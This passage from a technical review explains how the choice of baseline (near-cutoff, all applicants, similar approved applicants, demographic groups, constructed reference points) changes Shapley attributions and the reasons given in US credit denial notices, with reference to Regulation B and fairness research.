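The average approved applicant also changes with the lender's clientele. Suppose a marketing campaign attracts wealthier people, and the average income of approved applicants rises to 80 thousand dollars. The attribution to the declined applicant's income then changes from −30 to −40, and income becomes the leading reason, although the rule, the cutoff and the applicant's record are the same. The campaign can't move the near-cutoff baseline as far, because everyone in that group scores between 620 and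 635. By completeness, the attributions against any of them sum to between −55 and −70. The split among features can still change, because applicants with very different records can have the same score.

Neither explanation lists changes that would guarantee approval. If the declined applicant matched the near-cutoff group on the two leading features, with no late payment and 40 percent utilisation, the score would be 615, still five points below the cutoff.

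### The two comparisons in US credit law

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives lenders some choice between these comparisons. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* opens with the legislative history, in which legislators argued that people should learn, for example, that they had lived in the area too briefly or had recently changed jobs, not just that they didn't meet the lender's standards.

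The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* describes two ways for a lender with a scoring system to select its reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for "applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. The CFPB requires neither method and accepts any other whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one, though it doesn't define how similar they have to be.

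For a score that adds up points, both comparisons are feature attributions. The declined applicant gets 40 points for income and near-cutoff applicants get 45 on average, so income is 5 points below the average, which is its attribution in the table above. The CFPB's wording refers to the average of the factor scores, not the score of an applicant with average inputs. This uses the whole sample as the baseline, which avoids the problem that average inputs have with thresholds. A model with interactions has no separate score for each factor, so a lender that uses one needs a further rule, such as Shapley values, to divide the difference among the factors.

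The two comparisons rank the invented applicant's features in exactly opposite orders:

| Rank | Against near-cutoff applicants | Against all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payment (−30) | Income (−15) |
| 2 | Card utilisation (−20) | Credit history (−12) |
| 3 | Credit history (−6) | Card utilisation (−10) |
| 4 | Income (−5) | Late payment (0) |

A notice with two reasons would list the late payment and card utilisation under one method, and income and credit history under the other. The lender could defend either notice by citing the official interpretation. "Substantially similar" is therefore also a weak constraint, since a third method could resemble one of the two while contradicting the other.

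The difference between the two comparisons also depends on how many people the lender approves. The invented lender turns down its average applicant, who scores 602, so applicants near its cutoff are better than average, but they are worse than average at a lender that approves most people. In Sudjianto and Burakov's credit simulation, the lender declines only the riskiest 20 percent. Applicants just inside its cutoff averaged 0.62 accounts at least 30 days past due, compared with 0.38 in the population. At such a lender, late payments count less against an applicant who is compared with near-cutoff applicants than against one who is compared with the population average.

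Other parts of the interpretation limit what the applicant learns. The CFPB advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets lenders name a factor, such as "length of residence", without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. An applicant who reads "income" on a notice therefore can't tell whose income the lender compared with theirs.

Some refusals need no comparison. If a lender automatically declines anyone with a particular fault, such as a bankruptcy, it has to disclose that fault. The second invented lender, which declines anyone with a late payment or a utilisation above 50 percent, seems to fall under this provision. An applicant with both faults should see both on the notice, even if each has a tiny Shapley value against the population because either alone would have been enough for a refusal.

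These comments stayed the same while the law around them changed in 2025 and 2026. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the changes. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars, from 2022 and 2023, which had confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms owe applicants the same accurate reasons as other lenders. In April 2026 it published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which amended the provisions on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs. The rule removed the test for discriminatory effects but kept the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It left the notification duties and their interpretation in place.

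Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender should choose a baseline near the approval boundary. A notice explains why the lender declined the applicant rather than approving them, so the natural contrast is the standard for approval. The CFPB's first example uses near-cutoff applicants. The notice is also meant to educate applicants by showing them where they fell short of qualifying, which a comparison with someone far above the cutoff does badly. These are good reasons to prefer the near-cutoff group, but they don't make the comparison with all applicants improper, since the CFPB lists it too.

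### A rejected LendingClub applicant

Merrick and Taly made the comparison with approved applicants on real data. They trained a five-feature model on LendingClub loans to predict default, and treated the applications with the lowest predicted risk as accepted. They then explained an odd-looking rejection of a borrower with a high income and a predicted risk of 0.28. The table gives the borrower's attributions against all applications and against the accepted ones. A positive attribution raises the predicted risk.

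| Feature | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Average prediction for the baseline | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Only two features seem to matter when the borrower's application is compared with all applications, but all five count against the borrower when it is compared with only the accepted ones. Merrick and Taly conclude that without the second comparison, a reader would wrongly think that credit score, income and debt had played no part in the rejection.

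The result is less dramatic than it was for the invented applicant. Recently opened accounts are the leading reason under both baselines, and their attribution hardly changes. Most of the difference arises because the gap to explain is 0.23 instead of 0.14, and most of that increase goes to features that had no attribution under the first baseline. A notice that listed only the top reason would be the same under either baseline, but a notice meant to list four reasons could list only two under the first.

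The debt-to-income ratio gets zero attribution against all applications partly because positive and negative attributions cancel. When Merrick and Taly grouped the references by their attributions, as they did for bicycle rentals, the ratio got +0.04 against a group containing 24 percent of the applications, and −0.05 and −0.06 against two others containing 15 and 14 percent. The groups with the negative attributions had the highest average predicted risks, 0.18 and 0.22. Restricting the baseline to accepted applications therefore removes many of the comparisons in which the borrower's ratio lowered the predicted risk.

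The positive attribution for income is strange for a high-income borrower. Accepted applicants may have earned even more, or the model may use income together with other features, but Merrick and Taly don't discuss it. They also describe the accepted group as 15 percent of applications in the main text and 20 percent in the appendix. The case shows that the choice of group can make features appear in the attributions, but it covers only one applicant, whom they picked because the rejection was counter-intuitive.

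### Best values, high percentiles and the nearest passing record

Lenders can also construct a baseline instead of taking it from real applicants. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Wells Fargo, describes several ways to do this. The lender picks a reference point that the model would approve, then uses the Shapley formula, with that point as the single baseline, to divide the gap between it and the declined applicant among the model's features. The gap is a difference in log odds of default, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. The method works with any reference point, and the lender can use the same one for everybody or a different one for each applicant.

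Nair and colleagues say it is common to set every feature at or near its best value, but they consider percentiles, such as the median, more reasonable. Shanklin and colleagues note that the illustration in the paper uses a favourable 75th percentile for each feature, meaning a value better than about three quarters of people have. Nair and colleagues also describe the point on the approval boundary closest to the applicant, which they call the most favourable reference from the applicant's point of view. A lender could apply all three to the invented applicant, as in the table. Each cell gives the attribution, then the baseline's value in brackets.

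| Feature | Best values | 75th percentile | Nearest passing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −160 (200) | −35 (75) | −9.8 (49.8) |
| Card utilisation | −60 (0) | −40 (20) | −15.3 (44.7) |
| Late payments | −30 (0) | −30 (0) | −22.0 (0.27) |
| Credit history | −105 (40) | −27 (14) | −7.9 (7.6) |
| Score | −355 (920) | −132 (697) | −55 (620) |

The leading reason is different in every column. The best-values baseline represents an ideal, regardless of what is common. Nobody can do better than it on any feature, so no feature can count in an applicant's favour. The ranking of features mostly reflects how extreme each one's best value can be. Utilisation can't fall below zero, but income has no natural limit, so its attribution depends on the richest applicant in the lender's files. If that person earned 500 thousand dollars instead of 200 thousand, the declined applicant's income would get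 an attribution of −460. Few people would call the highest income on record normal, or say that an applicant was refused for not earning it.

The 75th percentile doesn't depend on one extreme record and sits between the typical and the ideal. But the lender calculates each feature's percentile separately, and few applicants may be better than three quarters of people on every feature. In this case the baseline scores 77 points above the cutoff, so it has the same surplus problem as the average approved applicant. A median of all applicants has the opposite problem at a strict lender, which may decline an applicant with median values. If so, the lender would have to use the median of approved applicants.

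The nearest passing point represents the smallest change that would have led to approval. It says nothing about what is common or ideal, apart from meeting the minimum. To find it, the lender has to define distance between quantities in different units, such as dollars and years. The table measures each change in standard deviations, which are 20 thousand dollars, 25 percentage points of utilisation, one late payment and six years of history. For a linear score and a cutoff of 620, the attributions against the nearest point are

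$$\phi_i = -\bigl(620 - f(x)\bigr)\,\frac{(w_i s_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_j s_j)^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $s_i$ its standard deviation. The shortest route to the cutoff changes each feature in proportion to how much the score responds to one standard deviation of it, and multiplying by the response again gives the square.

The fraction doesn't depend on the applicant's own values, so with a linear score every declined applicant gets the same ranking of reasons, and only the total differs. Late payments would be the leading reason even for someone who has never paid late, and that person's nearest passing point would have a negative number of late payments. The lender could rule out impossible values, but would then have to decide which values are possible. Even the 0.27 late payments in the table is a value no applicant can have. Measuring distance in the original units is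 worse. The late payment would then get −54.3 of the 55 points, only because a change of one late payment would count the same as a change of one thousand dollars.

Nair and colleagues also note that the lender estimates the boundary from data, so its position is uncertain, and that a reference that differs for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers. Because applicants can change some features more easily than others, they suggest searching for the nearest point along only the easier ones. If the declined applicant could change only utilisation, the nearest passing record would have a utilisation of 5 percent, and the whole −55 would go to that feature. The baseline would then reflect what the applicant could do, and would leave out the late payment because the lender had decided beforehand that nobody can undo one.

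A baseline also affects how a model's interactions enter the explanation. Nair and colleagues work this out for a model with two features and a product term, $f = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_{12}x_1x_2$. Switching the first feature from its baseline value $b_1$ to $x_1$ changes the output by $(x_1-b_1)(w_1 + w_{12}z)$, where $z$ is the other feature's value at that moment. It is $b_2$ in one order and $x_2$ in the other, so the average is

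$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - b_1)\left(w_1 + w_{12}\,\frac{x_2 + b_2}{2}\right)$$

If a model combines income with utilisation, the attribution to an applicant's income depends on the baseline's value for utilisation. Using two groups of approved applicants with the same average income as baselines could therefore produce different attributions for that applicant's income if the groups differ in utilisation.

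Shanklin and colleagues use an interaction to show that a sensible reference doesn't determine the order of the reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log odds of default, but only together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula divides the 4 equally, so each interacting feature gets 2, and a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the history or the utilisation alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the listed features. If the utilisation figure were an error in the credit file, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always solve the problem. When either of two faults is enough for a penalty, changing one leaves the penalty in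 place, so neither gets any credit in the ranking.

### Approved applicants with similar records

A lender that wants real people in its baseline can pick approved applicants whose records resemble the declined applicant's. Norm theory gives some support for this, since Kahneman and Miller held that an event brings similar cases to mind as its standard. Sudjianto and Burakov tested how much the choice of baseline matters, using the same Shapley calculation as Nair and colleagues, averaged over several references.

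They used the same five simulated runs as in their test of conditional evidence and fitted a model of many small decision trees in each. They defined a near-cutoff band of approved applicants whose odds of default were no more than about a quarter below the highest the rule accepts. This band held between 2,199 and 2,564 people per run. In each run, they then explained the model's output for 400 declined applicants, comparing each applicant with 50 references from the band. They tried two sets of references, one drawn at random and one made up of the 50 people who most often ended in the same final branch, or leaf, of the model's trees as the declined applicant, which means that the model sorted them alike.

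They again grouped related features and switched each group as a whole. With six groups, the exact calculation needed only 64 model outputs for each reference.

Replacing the random references with the most similar ones changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the declined applicants. The most common change, for 11 percent of them, was from delinquency (the record of late payments) to revolving credit (balance, limit and utilisation). For another 5 percent, the leading reason changed the other way.

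Other choices mattered much less. With the same references, the fitted model and the simulation's true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2 percent of applicants. Refitting the model with two other software packages changed the leading reason for between 3 and 6 percent. A lender that works to make its model accurate but chooses references for convenience may be neglecting the larger source of differences.

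The averages changed less than the individual explanations:

| | Random near-cutoff references | Most similar near-cutoff references |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution, delinquency | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Average attribution, revolving credit | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Delinquency is the leading reason | 57% | 51% |
| Revolving credit is the leading reason | 26% | 33% |

The attributions are in log odds of default, and positive ones count against the applicant. The average total was 1.48, or odds of default about 4.4 times those of the references. An auditor who looked only at these averages would see a mild shift and could miss that a third of the notices had a new leading reason.

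Sudjianto and Burakov describe one applicant in detail, chosen because the change was the largest of its kind in one run. The applicant had an account at least 90 days past due, a most recent delinquency one month old, and 53 percent utilisation.

| | Applicant | Random references | Most similar references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Card limit | $30,809 | $15,936 | $29,493 |
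| Share with an account 30 or more days past due | – | 54% | 100% |
| Attribution, delinquency | – | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Attribution, revolving credit | – | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total attribution | – | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references had the same average utilisation as the applicant, so revolving credit received almost none of the attribution. Delinquency received more than the whole score gap, and other features offset the excess. The similar references had all paid late too, but they were using about half as large a share of their credit as the applicant. Attribution therefore shifted from delinquency to revolving credit, which became the leading reason. The total hardly changed because completeness makes it equal to the score gap, and both sets of references came from the same narrow band of scores.

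The same applicant's credit history showed the opposite pattern. The oldest account was 294 months old, compared with an average of 81 months for the random references, yet the age of the credit file counted against the applicant by 0.40 because the simulation has a built-in rule that a new file is less risky than an old one at high utilisation. By the formula for interactions above, the effect of file age depends on the average of the applicant's and the reference's utilisation, which was high in most of these comparisons. Against the similar references, whose files were older and whose utilisation was lower, the attribution was zero. A notice citing this long credit history as a reason would be accurate about the model but baffling to the applicant, and the choice of references determines whether that reason could appear.

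The experiment used simulated records, so 32 percent isn't an estimate for real lenders. A smaller lender might have few similar applicants to choose from. Sudjianto and Burakov separately analysed real data on home equity loans, where the near-cutoff band held only 45 to 76 people. They drew 30 references for each applicant from that band.

### Faults that the similar applicants share

One objection to similar references is that they hide whatever the applicant shares with them. Suppose the approved applicants whose records are most similar to the invented applicant's also have one late payment. On average they have an income of $55,000, a utilisation of 10 percent and eight years of history, and score 639.

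| Feature | Applicant | Similar approved applicants | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| Card utilisation | 60 | 10 | −50 |
| Late payments | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit history | 5 | 8 | −9 |
| Score | 565 | 639 | −74 |

When the applicant was compared with near-cutoff applicants, the late payment was the leading reason for the refusal, but in this comparison it gets zero. It lowered the applicant's score by 30 points, more than half of the 55-point shortfall, and without it a utilisation of 35 percent would have been enough for approval. The CFPB forbids lenders to omit any principal reason for a refusal, so if the late payment was one, a notice that relied only on this comparison would break that rule.

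There is still a case for using the similar group as the baseline. Its members were approved despite a late payment, so comparing the applicant with them shows what made up for it. The applicant can't undo the late payment but can pay down the card, so this comparison may be the most useful one for a second application. Shanklin and colleagues also favour a reference near the boundary "in the direction of the denied applicant", which suggests using similar records, though they don't consider references who share the applicant's main fault.

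The explanation depends on who counts as similar, so a lender can make nearly any feature drop out by matching on it. If it chose approved applicants with the same card utilisation, utilisation would get zero instead, and the late payment could again get the largest attribution. Choosing references by how many leaves they share with the applicant takes this decision away from the lender, but it introduces a bias. These references are most likely to match the applicant on the features that the trees split on most often, which tend to be the features with the most influence on the score. An influential fault is therefore more likely than a minor one to disappear from the explanation.

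This effect appeared in the simulation but was limited. Delinquency lost about an eighth of its average attribution and was still the leading reason for half of the applicants. Even in the extreme case it kept an attribution of 0.61, because the applicant's delinquency was more serious than that of most of the similar references, only 40 percent of whom had an account 90 days past due. The true conditional weight of evidence was 2.01 for the delinquency and 1.05 for the revolving credit, so using similar references moved the more informative fault into second place. Weight of evidence and attribution measure different things, so this result is a warning but doesn't prove an error.

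Sudjianto and Burakov let the lender choose between the two sets of references, since both account for the whole gap. For the notice itself, the objection gives a reason to prefer random near-cutoff references, which don't leave out a fault just because the applicant has it and are close to the CFPB's own example. Similar approved applicants suit separate advice about how people with a comparable record passed.

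## Baselines drawn from the applicant's own demographic group

A baseline can consist of people who share the declined applicant's age, sex or ethnic group, whatever their credit records, instead of approved applicants with similar records. The normal case is then a typical member of the demographic group, so the explanation leaves out any disadvantage that the whole group shares.

### The applicant among people under 30

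Suppose the declined applicant is 29. The invented lender's average applicant under 30 has an income of $38,000, card utilisation of 62 percent, 1.2 late payments and four years of credit history, and scores 552. The last two columns of the table compare the under-30 average and the applicant, respectively, with the average of all applicants.

| Feature | Applicant | Average under 30 | Applicant against under-30s | Under-30s against everyone | Applicant against everyone |
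|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 38 | +2 | −17 | −15 |
| Card utilisation | 60 | 62 | +2 | −12 | −10 |
| Late payments | 1 | 1.2 | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Credit history | 5 | 4 | +3 | −15 | −12 |
| Score | 565 | 552 | +13 | −50 | −37 |

Every feature counts in the applicant's favour when the baseline is applicants under 30, even though the lender declined the application. The attributions are correct, because the applicant does have a slightly better record than most people of that age. But the average applicant under 30 scores 68 points below the cutoff, so a comparison with that average can't explain a refusal. A lender using this baseline would have no reasons to put in the notice. It could avoid this by using only approved applicants under 30. They all score at least 620, so the attributions would sum to −55 or less, and at least one feature would count against the applicant.

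With a linear score, each number in the last column is the sum of the two before it. If $g_i$ is the group's average for feature $i$ and $m_i$ the average for all applicants, then

$$w_i(x_i - m_i) = w_i(x_i - g_i) + w_i(g_i - m_i)$$

The first term on the right is the applicant's distance from the group, and the second is the group's distance from everyone. A group baseline keeps the first and drops the second, which is 50 points here.

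The explanation also changes abruptly at the edge of the group. If a fifth of the lender's applicants are under 30, the average applicant aged 30 or over scores 614.5. If the applicant turned 30 with the same record and score, the total would fall from +13 to −49.5. Income would fall from +2 to −19.25 and become the leading reason.

### A deduction for women

Suppose a model deducts 20 points from women, and half of the applicants are women. The attribution to an applicant's sex depends on the baseline:

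| Baseline | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −10 | +10 |
| Men | −20 | 0 |
| Women | 0 | +20 |

When the baseline is all applicants, the woman's attribution of −10 is the average of −20 against men and 0 against other women. If 90 percent of applicants were women, she would get only −2, because a disadvantage gets a smaller attribution against a population baseline when more applicants share it. The man would get +18, so the difference between them would still be 20 points. The difference is the same in every row of the table where the two have the same baseline. If the lender compares each of them with their own sex, both get zero, and the deduction disappears from every applicant's explanation.

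Something similar can happen even when a model doesn't use group membership. The invented lender's score doesn't use age, but it adds 3 points for each year of credit history, and someone who opened a first account at 18 can't have more than 12 years of history before turning 30. Under-30s therefore score an average of 15 points lower on this feature than applicants as a whole. With other under-30s as the baseline, the declined applicant's five years of history get an attribution of +3.

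Leaving a group feature out of the model doesn't remove its effects. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) tested models that predict loan defaults without using income or interest rates. The share of defaulters that the models caught still differed between income groups by 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points. Among the defaulters that the models missed, loan amount had the attribution that differed most between middle-income and low-income borrowers, averaging about −0.04 for middle-income borrowers and −0.11 for low-income borrowers. Low-income defaulters had borrowed less (a median of $10,000 against $16,000), and the models predicted lower risk for smaller loans, so loan amount partly stood in for income. Comparing low-income borrowers only with one another would hide much of this effect, since small loans are normal among them.

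### Comparing like with like

The argument for group baselines is that people usually judge a case against others of its kind. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a neural network that predicts death within fifteen years from health survey data. With the whole population as the baseline, the main reasons for a 74-year-old man's prediction were his age and sex. With older men as the baseline, his sex no longer contributed, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more because he was more active than most men his age. Chen et al. point out that an epidemiologist would be unlikely to compare him with a population that includes many young women.

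Chen and colleagues recommend grouping the reference cases by meaningful features that people can't change, such as age and gender. This lowers the attributions to those features, which they consider desirable because patients can't act on them. It may also produce fewer unrealistic hybrid inputs, such as a young person with an old person's blood pressure. In their test, they replaced features with the average for older men, in order of attribution. Attributions from the clustered baseline predicted the effects much better than those from a general-population baseline, but the replacement values came from the same group as the clustered baseline, so the test favoured it.

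*Do not explain without context* (2021) gives an example in which a group baseline is clearly more useful. It explains a model's estimate of a football goalkeeper's market value. His goalkeeping reflexes, rated 82, raise the estimate a lot when he is compared with all players and less when he is compared with other goalkeepers, and they lower it when he is compared with the best goalkeepers. All three answers are correct, but the first mostly reflects that he is a goalkeeper. Only the comparisons with other goalkeepers help a goalkeeper who wants to be worth more.

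An applicant under 30 can't change their age, so they may similarly want to know how they compare with others in their age group. It may help them to learn that their record is already better than that of most people their age. Norm theory gives some support to this comparison, as it does to comparison with similar approved applicants.

### When a disadvantage becomes normal

One objection to a group baseline is that it makes the group's disadvantage part of the normal case. If employers in a town pay women less than men, a low income is statistically normal for a woman there. Comparing a female applicant with other women then removes most of the attribution to her income, although the lender still deducts points for it. The baseline only describes what is typical, but the explanation can easily read as if her lower income were acceptable or didn't matter.

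Goalkeepers and outfield players have different jobs, so it makes sense to judge them by different standards. A lender, however, wants repayment from every borrower and applies one cutoff to all of them. Whether it should compare an applicant only with their own group therefore depends on whether the group difference is a good reason for a different standard. A 25-year-old cannot avoid having a short credit history, which is an argument for taking age into account when reading it. No similar argument supports a 20-point deduction for being a woman, but a baseline drawn from the applicant's own group removes both effects from the attribution.

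*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) compares a 67-year-old man with men over 60, finds that age and gender no longer matter, and suggests that he "actually may not have cause for concern". But his predicted risk of death doesn't depend on the baseline. The comparison with men over 60 shows only that his risk is not unusual for a man of his age, and a doctor deciding on treatment may care more about the risk itself.

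Group baselines also carry a risk of abuse, since a selectively chosen reference sample can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

### Explaining the gap between groups

Some researchers use Shapley values to explain the disparity itself. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, change the payoff. Everyone keeps their own values for the features in $S$ and takes the rest from random members of the population, and the payoff is the average output for one group minus the average output for the other. By completeness, the attributions add up to the gap between the groups. For a linear score, feature $i$ gets

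$$\Phi_i = w_i\,(\bar{x}_{i,A} - \bar{x}_{i,B})$$

where $\bar{x}_{i,A}$ and $\bar{x}_{i,B}$ are its averages in groups A and B. The 20-point deduction for women would get the full 20 points, whatever the share of women among applicants.

One test of this method used a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Its average prediction differed between men and women by 0.193. Retraining the model so that its output no longer depended on sex reduced the gap only to 0.184, and the two versions made the same prediction for more than 98 percent of the test cases. The attribution to sex correctly fell to zero, but those to marital status and family relationship rose, because the model had switched to features that carry much of the same information. Someone who checked only the attribution to sex would have thought the problem was solved, although the total of the attributions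 still showed the gap.

A total of zero can also be misleading. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) notes that differences between groups on single features can cancel out. If men earn $10,000 more than women on average but use 10 percentage points more of their card limits, the invented lender gives both groups the same average score, and the two opposite gaps show up only in the attributions.

Equal attributions also don't guarantee equal decisions. In 2020 Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, proposed comparing each feature's average attribution between groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that even if every feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups, the model's outputs may be distributed differently, and that outputs can have the same distribution when attributions don't. Suppose income and credit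 history each give half of the people in both groups +10 and the other half −10. In one group the same people do well on both, so their totals are +20 or −20. In the other, everyone who does well on one does badly on the other, so all the totals are 0. A cutoff 10 points above the average would approve half of the first group and nobody in the second.

A marginal baseline gives race or sex zero attribution when it isn't an input to the model. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) avoids this with a conditional baseline. The paper applies it to 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had rated for risk of reoffending. COMPAS didn't use race, but race's attribution for a prediction of reoffending was positive for every Black defendant (0.067 on average) and negative for every White defendant (−0.101 on average). These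 attributions measure how informative a defendant's race is about the prediction, including through features linked to race. They don't show that COMPAS would have rated the same person differently if only their race had changed.

Separating those two things requires causal assumptions. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that dividing a disparity among features ignores causal links between them, and describes a method that instead divides it among causal paths from the sensitive attribute to the outcome. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, splits the disparity into two parts, using 89,465 applications for home purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied Black applicants 7.9 percentage points more often. To estimate the direct effect of race, he gives everyone financial features drawn from the comparison group and changes only race, so one group's finances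 serve as the standard for both. He attributes about 77 percent of the gap to financial features such as debt and income, and the other 23 percent, or about 1.8 points, directly to race.

He calls the 23 percent a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination, but the proof assumes that the denial rate among people who have a certain financial record is the rate that would result if anyone were given that record. This is true only if no unmeasured factor, such as family wealth, affects both the record and the decision, and the paper explicitly allows for such factors. The split is therefore a rough estimate, and the direct part could be smaller or larger than 23 percent.

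### What US lenders may collect and use

US lenders often can't compute a baseline by sex or race, because they lack the data. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender generally may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It may ask in order to test its own compliance with the law, if it tells applicants they don't have to answer.

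Home loans are the main exception. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a lender must ask for the ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age of anyone applying for a loan to buy or refinance their main home. Applicants can refuse, but the lender must then note their ethnicity, race and sex as far as it can from their appearance or surname. For loans to small businesses, a separate rule requires some lenders to collect the race, ethnicity and sex of the main owners. The starting date is January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. The people who decide on the loans will not have access to these answers, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Slimmed Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

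Even when lenders hold demographic data, the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars them from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", unless the law makes an exception. Regulation B defines a credit transaction as every aspect of an applicant's dealings with the lender about the credit. The rules don't mention attribution baselines. But if a lender compared women only with women when it chose the reasons for a notice, an applicant's sex would affect what the lender told her, which seems hard to reconcile with the ban. Comparing groups afterwards to check for discrimination is closer to the reason home lenders collect the data.

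The law treats age differently, and partly accepts the argument for comparing applicants with others in their own group. A lender with a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, as long as it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as well as the younger age group it favours most. It may also score young applicants on a separate scorecard. BankersOnline's *Reg B* describes Federal Reserve commentary that allowed such a card for young people with limited job and credit histories. If a lender uses two cards, the natural baseline for a young applicant is other young applicants, since the other card may give different points for the same record. That baseline would still have to include approved applicants if the lender wanted to explain a refusal.

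The CFPB's final rule of April 2026, which took effect on July 21 (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026), also matters for stand-in features because it removed the test for discriminatory effects. A lender still may not use a neutral criterion as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a protected group. Points for a long credit history are therefore lawful under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act even though they put young applicants at a disadvantage, unless the lender adopted them for that purpose. This gives lenders less reason to measure the gaps that group baselines hide. Claims about discriminatory effects remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws are unchanged (Mondaq, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The rule may not last in its present form, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association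 of community development corporations sued over it on October 29, 2026, according to a press release from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

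## Whether one baseline is correct and who should choose it

The declined applicant's leading reason changed with the baseline, although the record and the score stayed the same. Some researchers conclude that there must be a correct baseline, and others would average over many so that no single one matters much. A third group holds that each baseline corresponds to a different question, so the answers should differ. Critics of attribution doubt that any baseline can make these numbers good reasons for a decision. The choice between these views affects what the applicant learns and how the lender's model reviewer and a regulator can use an explanation.

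### The search for a correct baseline

If a baseline value is supposed to remove a feature's information, some values will do this better than others, and researchers can test which. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, describe a network's output as a sum of patterns. A pattern is a group of features that has an effect only when all of them are present, such as the forehead, eyes and beak in a picture of a bird. The effect of the pattern $S$ is

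$$U(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, f(x_T,\, b_{N \setminus T})$$

The effect of a pattern $S$ is the output when the features in $S$ come from the case and the rest from the baseline, minus the effects of all the smaller patterns inside $S$. Shapley values split each pattern's effect equally among its features.

A badly chosen baseline can make a simple model look complicated. Ren and colleagues give the example $f = w(x_1-2)(x_2-3)$ with the input (3,4), where the output is $w$. With the baseline (2,3), neither feature has an effect alone and their interaction adds $w$, so each feature gets $w/2$. With the baseline (1,1), the first feature has an effect of $-4w$ alone, the second has an effect of $-3w$ alone, and their interaction adds $6w$, so the attributions become $-w$ and 0. Ren and colleagues prove that, for a product like this one, $m$ wrong baseline values can split a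 single pattern into as many as $2^m$. They therefore regard the baseline that gives the simplest account of the model as the correct one and propose a way to learn it.

They compared baselines by the strength of the patterns that remained or appeared after masking, relative to the original patterns. Lower numbers are better.

| Images | Zero | Average | Blurred | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
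| Handwritten digits | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Small photographs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline did best on both sets, as expected of a method designed to reduce these patterns. The ranking of the familiar baselines changed between the sets. Zero was the worst choice for digits but beat the average and blurred baselines on photographs. Sarpong and Commey, however, call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommend one of the other two.

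This test cannot choose a baseline for the lender with the linear score, because each feature forms its own pattern whatever the baseline. The second lender approves only people with no late payment and a utilisation of 50 percent or less, so its rule is a product of two conditions. The baseline that reduces this rule to one pattern is a person who fails both conditions. The declined applicant also fails both, so both features match the baseline and get zero. A baseline that passes both conditions gives each fault −1/2, but is incorrect by this test because it produces extra patterns. With the baseline the test selects, the model reviewer would get a compact description of the rule, but the applicant would get no reasons and the regulator would see a notice that omitted both faults.

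Faithfulness tests can't identify the correct baseline either. Stiller and colleagues trained two versions of their explainer on a model of fluid flowing through porous material, one with a zero baseline and one with each sample's average. On a fine grid, their faithfulness scores were 0.950 and 0.985, where 1 is perfect. They did not consider the choice of baseline to have a meaningful effect on faithfulness, but the two versions gave very different pictures of which regions mattered. Faithfulness scores measure how well attributions fit the comparison set by the baseline, so two incompatible explanations can both score well. Stiller and colleagues do rule out some baselines, though this doesn't leave a single correct one. For example, zero permeability blocks the flow through a region instead of removing information about it, so they recommend using an average permeability.

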